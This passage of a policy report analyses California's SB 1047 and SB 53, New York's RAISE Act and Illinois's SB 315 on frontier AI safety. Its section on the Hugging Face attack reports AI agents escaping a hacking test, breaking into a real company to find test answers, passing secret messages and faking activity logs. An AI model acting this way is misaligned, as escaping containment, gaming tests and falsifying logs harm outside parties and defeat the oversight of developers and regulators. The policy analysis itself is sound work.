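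The letter also said the key dilemma in regulation came from the speed of AI progress, which made rules urgent but also meant they could go out of date quickly. Anthropic proposed adaptable regulation, with more prescriptive rules perhaps two or three years later, once best practices were better established. It did not suggest slowing progress. By November 2026, Amodei, who signed the letter, was calling for a legal speed limit.

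### The bill that reached the governor

The Appropriations Committee approved the amended bill 11 to 3 on 15 August. The Assembly passed it 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to the changes 30 to 9 the next day, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Although the bill had become weaker, votes against it in the Senate rose from one to nine after much of the technology industry campaigned against it over the summer.

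The final text, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), kept the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million. It also covered models that a company made by further training a covered model, if that training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

Under the bill, a developer needed reasonable cybersecurity, the ability to shut the model down, and a safety and security protocol before training began. The shutdown had to cover training in progress and any copies the developer controlled, but not copies others had downloaded. This exclusion addressed the open source community's fear that the bill would make it impossible to publish a model's weights. The protocol had to describe the conditions for a shutdown, and the developer had to publish it, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety.

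After training, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", the final text's term for the listed disasters. The developer also had to keep records that would let others repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not make the model available if there was "an unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

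SB 1047 would also have required a company to judge the risk acceptable before using its own model, except for uses exclusively related to training or evaluating the model or to complying with the law. Having the model write code for its successor would probably have counted as a use that required this judgment. The EU Act is much less clear about a model that stays in the laboratory and works on its own successor.

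As under the EU's Code of Practice, developers would have assessed their own models and would not have needed a permit. SB 1047 differed in letting an American court review their decisions. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, the court would have considered the quality of its protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of developers of similar models. This would have put some pressure on companies to match their most careful competitors, though less if all of them were careless.

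The final bill dropped the June plan for a certificate before release. It instead required developers to have an independent audit every year from 2026 and to publish a redacted copy of the report. An auditor could therefore find fault with a company's procedures but could not delay a release.

The bill would have required developers to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours. These included a model acting without a user's request, or the theft of its weights, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The bill would also have protected employees from retaliation for warning the authorities about unreasonable risks, even when the model was too small for the rest of the bill to cover.

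The final bill based fines on the cost of the computing power used for training. For a model trained with $500 million of computing power, the maximum was $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one. The Attorney General could also seek damages, including punitive damages, and companies could not use contracts to shift their liability to customers.

### How far the bill went towards limiting pace

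Under the final bill, the hypothetical developer planning fivefold growth could have carried out its whole plan as long as each model had a protocol, tests and safeguards. The Government Operations Agency would have updated the compute threshold every year from 2027, but it could only have changed which models the duties covered.

The February version of the bill came closer to a limit on pace, because a bar on starting training can stop a company from building a model at all. Like the stop in the EU's Code of Practice, the bar could have delayed a company for as long as nobody knew of adequate safeguards, but it did not set how fast companies could develop models.

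Wiener did not present the bill as a way to slow AI development. He told reporters in August that it was "not going to in any way impede innovation" (Fortune, 2024). In his statement for the Assembly committee, he argued that the bill would help the AI industry grow, because it planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster for startups and researchers. He criticised the "unchecked growth of new technology", but he wanted somebody to evaluate and reduce the risks as it grew.

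The legislators knew about proposals to limit pace. The Assembly committee's analysis reprinted part of the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause, including a remark by OpenAI that leading developers might at some point agree to limit the growth of compute. The committee used the letter to show that the risks were urgent. A few pages earlier, it had reassured readers that the bill did not ban AI above a certain compute threshold or create a licensing regime. The bill's supporters treated the idea that it capped compute as a misconception to correct, which suggests they thought an actual cap would lose them votes.

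### Newsom's veto message

Much of Silicon Valley opposed the bill (*Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, Los Angeles Times, 2024). But Newsom made few of the usual arguments against regulation in his veto message. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting (Newsom, 2024). He wanted companies to adopt safety protocols and bad actors to face clear and enforceable consequences, and he rejected the idea that states should not regulate national security risks. On the blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz found this hard to reconcile with a veto, since the bill's main effect would have been to make companies that spend $100 million on a model write, publish and follow safety protocols.

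Newsom's central objection was that the bill regulated models based on their cost and compute instead of their risks. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so, and that a law covering only the largest ones could give the public a "false sense of security". The February version of the bill would have covered some of these smaller models through a clause on similar performance, which the Legislature had dropped by June. Newsom did not mention the dropped clause or the agency's duty to update the compute threshold.

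The objection to regulating models by size would be stronger against a cap on compute, because a cap would stop a developer from building a harmless large model, not just make the developer pay for unnecessary tests. But some other limits on pace, such as a waiting period before new models take part in AI research, could apply to models of any size.

The worry about false security applies less to limits on pace. If a law requires companies to withhold models that pose unreasonable risks, people may reasonably conclude that the models on sale are safe. A limit on pace doesn't imply that any particular model is safe, and its supporters usually favor it because they think nobody can yet tell. A cap on compute could still mislead the public if small models below the cap kept getting more dangerous.

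Newsom also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He thought it applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. France, Germany and Italy had made a similar argument in the EU negotiations. The argument works well for hiring software, but it doesn't fit the disasters that SB 1047 addressed. Somebody who wants help with a biological weapon can ask a general-purpose chatbot, and a thief who steals a model's weights can use it anywhere. Newsom also overstated the burden on basic functions. The duties fell mainly on the company that trained the model, and a shop that used it to answer customers' questions had none. The argument about use is about as strong against a limit on pace as it is against SB 1047, since both regulate models regardless of how people use them.

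Newsom wrote that he would not settle for a solution without "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not define the phrase, but he presumably meant evidence on how quickly the systems are improving and which dangers they are likely to pose. A limit on pace needs this evidence more than SB 1047 did. A legislature can require "reasonable care" and leave courts to work out what it means, but a limit on pace needs a number that somebody has to defend. The objection would lose its force once the evidence was available, though, and an analysis showing that capabilities were growing faster than safeguards would be an argument for a limit.

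The veto message opens by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Newsom credited this to the state's research institutions, workforce and intellectual freedom, and later warned against "curtailing the very innovation" that serves the public good. He did not claim that companies would leave. Still, California's position in the industry would be a much stronger argument against a limit on pace. SB 1047 would have required these companies to spend money and some management time, whereas a state limit on pace would have slowed work on their main product. If the limit applied only to companies in California, it would have slowed 32 of the 50 leaders and left the other 18 free to overtake them.

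Newsom's veto message did not include several common arguments against limits on pace. He did not mention China or argue that the bill was unconstitutional or conflicted with federal law. Nor did he discuss whether AI development was too fast. He took the technology's speed as given, writing that regulation must "keep pace with the technology itself". The message is therefore only indirect evidence of why California has no limit on pace, and Newsom may have had other reasons that he did not make public.

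After the veto, Wiener disputed that the bill was about speculative dangers. He told KQED that it addressed harms "that people are trying to perpetrate today", and that the question was whether large models would make it easier to shut down the electric grid or build a chemical weapon. He did not have the votes to override Newsom, which takes two thirds of each house. The bill's 30 votes in the Senate would have been enough, but its 48 in the Assembly were six short. Newsom had promised to work with the Legislature and outside experts on another approach, and the experts' report became the basis for Wiener's next bill, SB 53.

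## California's SB 53, enacted in 2025

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom appointed a group of experts to advise on what a frontier AI law should contain. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Wiener wrote much of the group's advice into Senate Bill 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. SB 53 has each developer write its own safety rules and lets the state fine it for breaking them, whereas SB 1047 would have let a court decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care.

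### The expert report

The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. The report bases its argument on how little outsiders know about where developers get their data, how they secure and test their models, and what happens after release. The experts drew a lesson from the tobacco industry, whose own research had pointed to the dangers of smoking long before the public heard about them.

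The experts therefore recommended that developers publish more about their safety practices. Because developers won't volunteer everything, they also wanted legal protection for outside evaluators who test models and for employees who report dangers. Incident reporting would catch problems these measures missed, since even a perfect safety policy can't prevent every accident. They expected that existing regulators could act on some of these reports without new powers over AI.

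Newsom's veto message had asked for an "empirical trajectory analysis" before the state regulated. The experts replied that evidence can include simulations, theory and the history of other technologies, so a government doesn't have to wait until it observes a harm. For example, people can predict the damage from a nuclear weapon without seeing one explode. The experts were unsure whether the most extreme warnings about AI were right, but thought inaction would do great harm if so.

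A government that regulates early may lock in rules that don't work, and one that waits may leave people unprotected. Cuéllar and co-authors call this an "evidence dilemma" in a Carnegie study. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing more evidence for later laws.

Limiting the pace of development would be another response to the same dilemma, because it would give the evidence time to catch up. The experts took no position on particular bills, and none of their eight principles concerns how fast capabilities should grow. Their approach works only if the evidence arrives in time. California's first official summary of incidents is due from 1 January 2027, fifteen months after Newsom signed the law. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, they will become more than seven times larger in that period.

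### Passage

SB 53 began in early 2025 as a smaller bill on whistleblowers and CalCompute, the public computing cluster. On 9 July, Senator Scott Wiener's office announced amendments based on the experts' recommendations (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the amended bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch".

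Legislators also narrowed other provisions before passing the bill. Earlier drafts let the Attorney General update the definitions of who the law covers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. In the final version, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes, which the Legislature has to pass. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also reduced the number of employees with whistleblower protection.

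Third-party verification fared worst of the experts' main recommendations. Their report lists whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as "key instruments to increase transparency". The Legislature copied this sentence into the statute's findings but left out third-party evaluations.

The Senate gave its final approval on 13 September by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan. It had passed the stronger SB 1047 by 30 votes to 9 at the same stage, so the bill didn't need to be weakened to get through the Senate. Newsom, however, had vetoed SB 1047, and he signed SB 53. Wiener later told KQED that he had worked hard with the governor on a bill "that is meaningful and impactful, and that he would sign".

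### Who the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It drops SB 1047's cost test, so its coverage does not shrink as computing gets cheaper.

Anyone who trains or starts to train such a model is a frontier developer. The heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Revenue is a poor guide to what a model can do, so a well-funded laboratory with $100 million in sales could train the most capable model in the world without having to write a safety framework. It would still have to publish basic facts about the model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But SB 53 sets fines only for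 large frontier developers, not for smaller ones that ignore these duties.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escapes its developer's or user's control, or carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

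### What large developers must publish

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework covering ten topics. These include how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages risks from using its models internally. It must review the framework at least once a year.

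The developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The developer can publish it on the day of release, so the law creates no waiting period. Nobody in the state government has to approve or read the report. The hypothetical developer planning fivefold growth could still carry out its entire plan.

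The most novel duty covers models used inside the company. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, the developer must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. From these summaries, the state could in principle learn how a company uses an unreleased model to build the next one. But the summaries are confidential, and the statute does not list them with the incident reports and employees' reports that officials may forward to the Legislature and the federal government.

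### A standard the developer writes itself

SB 53 requires a company to keep the promises in its framework but doesn't dictate what those promises must be. The framework has to describe "how" the developer approaches each of the ten topics, so a developer breaks the law by leaving out a topic but not by taking a weak approach to it.

Suppose outside testers get past the filters on two companies' new models and obtain instructions for making a weapon. The first company's framework rules out releasing a model in this state, while the second's promises to consider the test results and apply whatever safeguards the company finds appropriate. If both release their models anyway, the danger to the public is the same, but the first company has broken the law and the second probably hasn't.

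The first company could avoid this problem next time by adopting the vaguer wording. It would have to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, but it would not have to convince any official. This gives companies a reason to promise less. A company that wants to look responsible has a reason to promise more, but it could get most of that benefit from a voluntary statement outside the framework, as long as the statement did not mislead the public about how the company manages catastrophic risk.

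SB 53 could produce an enforceable limit on pace if a company wrote into its framework that it would pause development at some level of capability, because the state could then fine it for continuing. But the law doesn't forbid companies from weakening or dropping such commitments. KQED reported in July 2026 that, according to the Future of Life Institute's latest AI Safety Index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their models approached certain red lines.

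There is a decent case for letting companies write the standard, since they hold most of the technical expertise and nobody in 2025 could list with confidence the precautions that work. Companies can try different methods, and legislators can compare them because the frameworks are published. The law also goes further than voluntary commitments, because a company can no longer silently drop a safeguard when a competitor is about to overtake it. But the case depends on somebody checking the frameworks and raising the standard later. The Legislature partly conceded this when it wrote in its findings that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", which SB 1047 would have made a legal duty.

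### Incidents, whistleblowers and fines

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The office's reporting form requires only the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use.

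The definition of an incident is very narrow. It covers four kinds of event:

1. access to, changes to or theft of a model's weights, without authorisation, that leads to death or injury
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
3. loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
4. deception by a model against its developer, outside a test designed to elicit it, that subverts the developer's controls or monitoring and shows materially increased catastrophic risk

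SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incident. Only one of them can apply before someone is hurt or the damage becomes catastrophic: a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. If thieves copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was harmed, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the theft.

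The whistleblower chapter protects employees who warn the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send the employee who made the report monthly updates, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a warning contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The chapter covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who trains models and discovers a danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

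Under SB 53, only the Attorney General can seek fines, which depend on how severe the violation is and can't exceed $1 million each. SB 1047 would have capped the fine for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the compute used to train the model. It covered only models whose compute cost more than $100 million, so that cap would always have been above $10 million.

| Subject | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
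|---|---|---|
| Standard of safety | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | The developer's own framework |
| Release of a dangerous model | Prohibited if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed unless the framework rules it out |
| Internal use | Only if the risk is acceptable, with exceptions | Summaries of any risk assessments |
| Shutdown capability | Required | No such duty |
| Protection of weights | Reasonable cybersecurity | A description of the company's practices |
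| Independent audit | Every year | A description of how it uses outside assessors |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including some events without injury | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Court orders before harm | Available to the Attorney General | No provision |
| Maximum fine | 10 percent of compute cost, 30 percent for later violations | $1 million per violation |
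| Harm needed before a fine for unsafe conduct | Yes, or an imminent threat | No |

SB 53 is stricter in the last row because the state can fine a large developer for departing from its own framework even if nothing goes wrong.

### The first complaint

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the first public accusation under it came within six weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged OpenAI had broken its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classified the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The group read the framework as requiring special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. It found no sign that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place.

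OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, according to Fortune. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report it published with the model. The dispute shows the weak point of letting a company write its own standard, because SB 53 has no rule for interpreting an ambiguous framework and the company that wrote the framework is the natural authority on what it meant.

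Disclosure let outsiders such as the Midas Project compare OpenAI's promise with its conduct, since both were in published documents. But the group could only make an accusation, because SB 53 leaves fines to the Attorney General, who is not known to have acted on the complaint.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal hacking test and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally prevent cyberattacks to measure the models' full ability. The agents found a previously unknown flaw in the one service connecting their test environment to the outside, reached the internet, and attacked Hugging Face to find the answers to the test.

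Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. It caused no deaths, injuries or billion-dollar losses, so only the clause on deception could apply. Even so, it looks like the sort of event for which California wrote the law.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) examine each part of that clause in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They think the agents may have deceived OpenAI, but that the facts public in July didn't settle the question. The exception for tests probably didn't apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking on a specific task and hadn't planned for an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet is that the incident must show materially increased catastrophic risk. They object that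 a developer often can't know this without the kind of investigation a report is supposed to start.

The argument for a duty to report got stronger after the hearing. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 700 agents had joined the attack. Faking logs comes close to the statute's description of deceiving a developer to subvert its monitoring. But the statute's condition about catastrophic risk must also be met, and the emergency office did not change its view. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was never meant to catch every security breach at an AI company.

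Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts, and SB 53 didn't cover those either. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The public can't easily find out, because incident reports and summaries of internal use are exempt from California's public records law.

Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He is probably right about reporting, because the bill's reporting duty included some cases of a model acting on its own. Whether the bill would have prevented the attack is much less certain. Its rule on internal use exempted evaluations, and the agents escaped during one, but its cybersecurity and audit duties might have led OpenAI to build a better test environment.

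### The Attorney General's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta told Reuters in February that his office was building an AI accountability programme. Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that Bonta opened an investigation of OpenAI in September and then subpoenaed the company.

In November, Bonta sued OpenAI. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. By its own account, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

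The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. SB 53 may still matter in the case, because an unfair competition claim can rest on a breach of another statute. But Bonta wants a court to order changes at OpenAI, which the older laws allow, while SB 53 provides only for a fine of up to $1 million per violation. This supports the expert group's view that existing law could meet some of the need for regulation.

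The suit also suggests that the state learned little through SB 53. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of withholding "the full universe of incidents known to the company" and of answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations in court. Even so, the state's chief enforcer needed subpoenas to ask about the most serious AI incident of the year.

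### Has disclosure changed what companies do?

Supporters of disclosure expect it to work in several ways. A company that has to describe its precautions in public may take better ones to avoid embarrassment or fines. Watchdogs and competitors can point out broken promises. Legislators can use the disclosures to write stronger laws.

Critics doubted from the start that this would be enough. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Newsom himself said the bill "does a little, not enough".

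Arnold and Llerena add that disclosure can make conduct worse. If a company must report on its risk assessments but no law sets a minimum for them, it has a reason to do fewer or less rigorous ones. SB 53 partly guards against this by requiring the company to explain in its framework how it assesses risks from internal use and then to do what it wrote, although the company could write that it does very little.

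The first year mostly supports the critics. The one clear dispute over a framework ended in an argument about wording, the largest incident fell outside the reporting duty, and leading companies kept weakening their promises to pause. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed its agents' attack and let METR and Redwood investigate, but it limited the investigation to 18 days of activity, even though it had noticed irregularities in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. A law requiring disclosure of the incident could have kept OpenAI from choosing what outsiders saw.

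A year is a short time to judge the law, though, and nobody can observe what the companies would have done without it. SB 53 may have discouraged some careless decisions that never became public. Its effect on later legislation is easier to see. By August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, was asking California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The attack probably did more to prompt this request than any published framework, but it exposed a specific gap that legislators could fix.

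Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the law, want the state to improve its ability to evaluate models, ensure that serious incidents are reported to it, and prepare for recursive self-improvement. In December 2026, Attorney General Bonta and state senator Josh Becker went further and introduced a bill with "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*.

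## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

The New York Legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 12 June 2025, three months before California's legislators passed SB 53. Like the vetoed SB 1047, the bill prohibited developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only if the Legislature then replaced most of it with the text of SB 53. Illinois enacted a similar law in July 2026 and became the first state to require yearly independent audits.

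### The bill the Legislature passed

Two Democrats, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, sponsored the RAISE Act. The version introduced in March 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), included three provisions that were removed before the June vote. It required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, protected employees and contractors who warned of serious risks, and required any company whose planned training would make it a "large developer" to publish a safety protocol before it started.

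The version that passed, an updated print of the same *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), was still much stronger than the law California later enacted. It applied to companies that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute to train such models. Each company needed a written protocol, "appropriate safeguards", and test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. A company could not deploy a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. The cause had to be a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model committing a serious crime with no meaningful human intervention.

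Besides sales, "deploy" covered a company's internal use of a model, except to train or develop that model, evaluate a frontier model, or comply with the law. If a laboratory used a finished model to write its successor's code, the exemption for developing "the frontier model" probably wouldn't have applied, because the successor is a different model. The bar on deployment would then have covered the use that matters most for recursive self-improvement. The protocol also had to describe how the company tested whether a model could help create another frontier model in a way that increased the risk.

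Developers would have judged their own models, as under SB 1047, and would not have needed a permit. But the Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction, or for a fine of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Developers also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, even if nobody had been hurt. These incidents included the theft of a model's weights, or a model acting without a user's request, if the event gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm.

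### Hochul's rewrite

New York's governor has unusual control over a bill after it passes. By tradition, lawmakers don't send a bill over until the governor asks, as MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* explains, and for a controversial bill this can take until the end of the year. Hochul waited until December. By then Newsom had signed SB 53, so she had a finished alternative.

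The governor can also bargain over a bill's text by offering to sign it if lawmakers promise to amend it soon afterwards. These changes, known in New York as chapter amendments, are usually adjustments, but Hochul proposed replacing the whole RAISE Act with a minimally changed SB 53, according to Lapowsky's report for the news site Transformer on the governor's draft. Bloomberg Government's *NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025), based on a copy of the proposal, also described it as closely mirroring California's law.

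Governor Hochul's version removed the bar on deployment, replaced the compute-cost test with a revenue test, cut the maximum fine to $1 million and gave companies 15 days to report an incident. Legislators received it as a take-it-or-leave-it offer. City & State's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) reported that a veto appeared likely if this was her final offer, because legislative leaders would not accept a straight copy of California's law.

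Julie Samuels, who heads the industry group Tech:NYC, supported matching California's law, arguing that two states with similar rules would have "just created a national standard". But Lapowsky's sources said Hochul went further than Tech:NYC had asked, and that the group preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's. One source suspected that an industry-funded super PAC running attack ads against Bores had scared Hochul. Her spokesperson said campaign donations do not affect government decisions.

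The two sides settled in time, and Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported that Hochul signed the bill on 19 December, a week after President Trump's executive order against state AI laws. In her approval message, quoted in Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

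That is a fair criticism of the bar on deployment, since "unreasonable risk" leaves a great deal for companies and courts to interpret. But vagueness doesn't explain the rest of the rewrite, because the original $100 million threshold for compute spending and $10 million fine were as specific as the $500 million revenue threshold and $1 million fine that replaced them.

The sponsors won back the 72-hour deadline, a stricter standard for safety frameworks and a new state office to run the law, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). They lost the ban on deployment and the compute-cost test. Before the deal, one of Lapowsky's sources feared that SB 53, which was "always meant to be a floor", would become the ceiling for every state. Bores thought the outcome disproved this and called SB 53 "merely a first step".

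The promised amendments passed the second chamber on 11 March 2026, and Hochul signed them on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The June text was due to take effect 90 days after her first signature, or around 19 March. New York therefore seems to have had a ban on deploying dangerous frontier models for about a week, until the amendments replaced the text and moved the start date to 1 January 2027.

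### What each version required

| Subject | As introduced, March 2025 | As passed, June 2025 | As amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploying a model that creates an unreasonable risk | Prohibited | Prohibited | No prohibition |
| Companies with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
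| Independent audit | Every year | None | None |
| Special protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None | None |
| Maximum fine, first violation | 5 percent of compute cost | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, later violations | 15 percent of compute cost | $30 million | $3 million |
| Court orders to stop a violation | Available | Available | No provision |

*New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, wrongly lists the audits and the whistleblower section among the provisions that the 2026 amendments removed. The Legislature had already dropped both from the bill it passed in June 2025, about six months before Hochul made her proposal.

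Much of the reduction in fines also came early. For a company that had spent $1 billion on compute for its frontier models, the March bill allowed a fine of $50 million for a first violation. The June bill cut this to $10 million, and the final law cut it to $1 million.

Like California's, the revenue test means that a company that has raised a lot of money but sells little needs no safety framework. Critics of the rewrite also pointed to Chinese developers, which tend to have lower revenue. The June bill covered some models made by knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the output of a larger one to get similar capabilities. Lapowsky reports that the aim was to cover companies like China's DeepSeek, and one of her sources complained that Hochul's version "just let China off the hook".

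The distillation clause would have covered fewer companies than that complaint suggests. A distilled model counted as a frontier model if its own training compute cost more than $5 million, but the bill applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on frontier models. A company whose only frontier model was a distilled one that cost $6 million would have been exempt.

The final law is broader than the June bill in one respect. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must report serious incidents and publish basic facts about the model, regardless of the company's spending or revenue. But as in California, only large frontier developers can be fined for breaking these duties.

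### What New York adds to California's model

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) takes most of its substance from SB 53, including the definition of catastrophic risk, the ten topics of the safety framework, the transparency reports, and the regular summaries of risks from internal use. New York added provisions on the information the state receives and how it enforces the law.

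A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one has, which makes it harder to delay a report by prolonging an internal investigation.

But New York also copied California's definition of an incident, which is the bigger problem. California's emergency office decided that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents didn't meet the threshold for a report. Because New York uses the same wording, a company there could decide it doesn't have to report a similar attack. That position would have been much harder to defend under the June bill, because a model acting on its own could count as an incident before anyone died or was injured.

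**Frameworks.** New York requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each of the ten topics, while California's SB 53 asks how the developer approaches them. New York's wording addresses a weakness of SB 53, under which a company can protect itself by promising very little. New York's Attorney General can seek a fine if a company fails to publish a compliant framework, and could argue that a page of generalities is not detailed, though a detailed account of weak precautions would still comply.

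A new office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will receive the reports and can write rules to implement the law. Cooley notes that the department already handles cyber incident reports from the companies it regulates, and that the agency administering SB 53 has no similar rulemaking power. The new office may also consider additional reporting or publication requirements. It could perhaps use this power to ask for reports of near misses such as the Hugging Face attack, though a developer might argue in court that the office was rewriting the statute's definition of an incident.

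The office can fine a company only over the ownership statement and fee described below. If a company fails to report an incident or follow its framework, only the Attorney General can sue.

Every two years, or sooner if the facts change, a large developer must file a statement that names its offices, contacts and owners. A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company must list only holders of at least 50 percent. Large developers also pay fees to share the cost of administering the law.

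Under the rule that enforces this, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without a current statement and payment. Although this sounds like the strictest rule in the act and covers development as well as release, a company can satisfy it by filing a form about itself and paying. The office doesn't assess the model, and a company need not file again merely because it has built a new one. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, which is less than a thousandth of the revenue of any company the rule covers.

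**Fines.** The maximum for a first violation is $1 million, as in California, but it rises to $3 million for later ones.

New York's law is weaker than California's in that it has no special protection for employees who report dangers. Gounardes still told City & State that New York had passed "the strongest law in the country". That claim was defensible in December 2025 on incident reporting and the regulator's powers.

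### Illinois adds an auditor

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. He wanted Congress to pass similar legislation but said it had been unwilling to, according to the Daily Herald. Illinois lawmakers estimated that their state, California and New York together make up about 40 percent of the US AI market (Dougherty, Capitol News Illinois, 2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three states have already created a national standard in practice, since leading developers will offer their models in all of them (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). If so, one of them can raise the minimum for the whole country by adding a duty.

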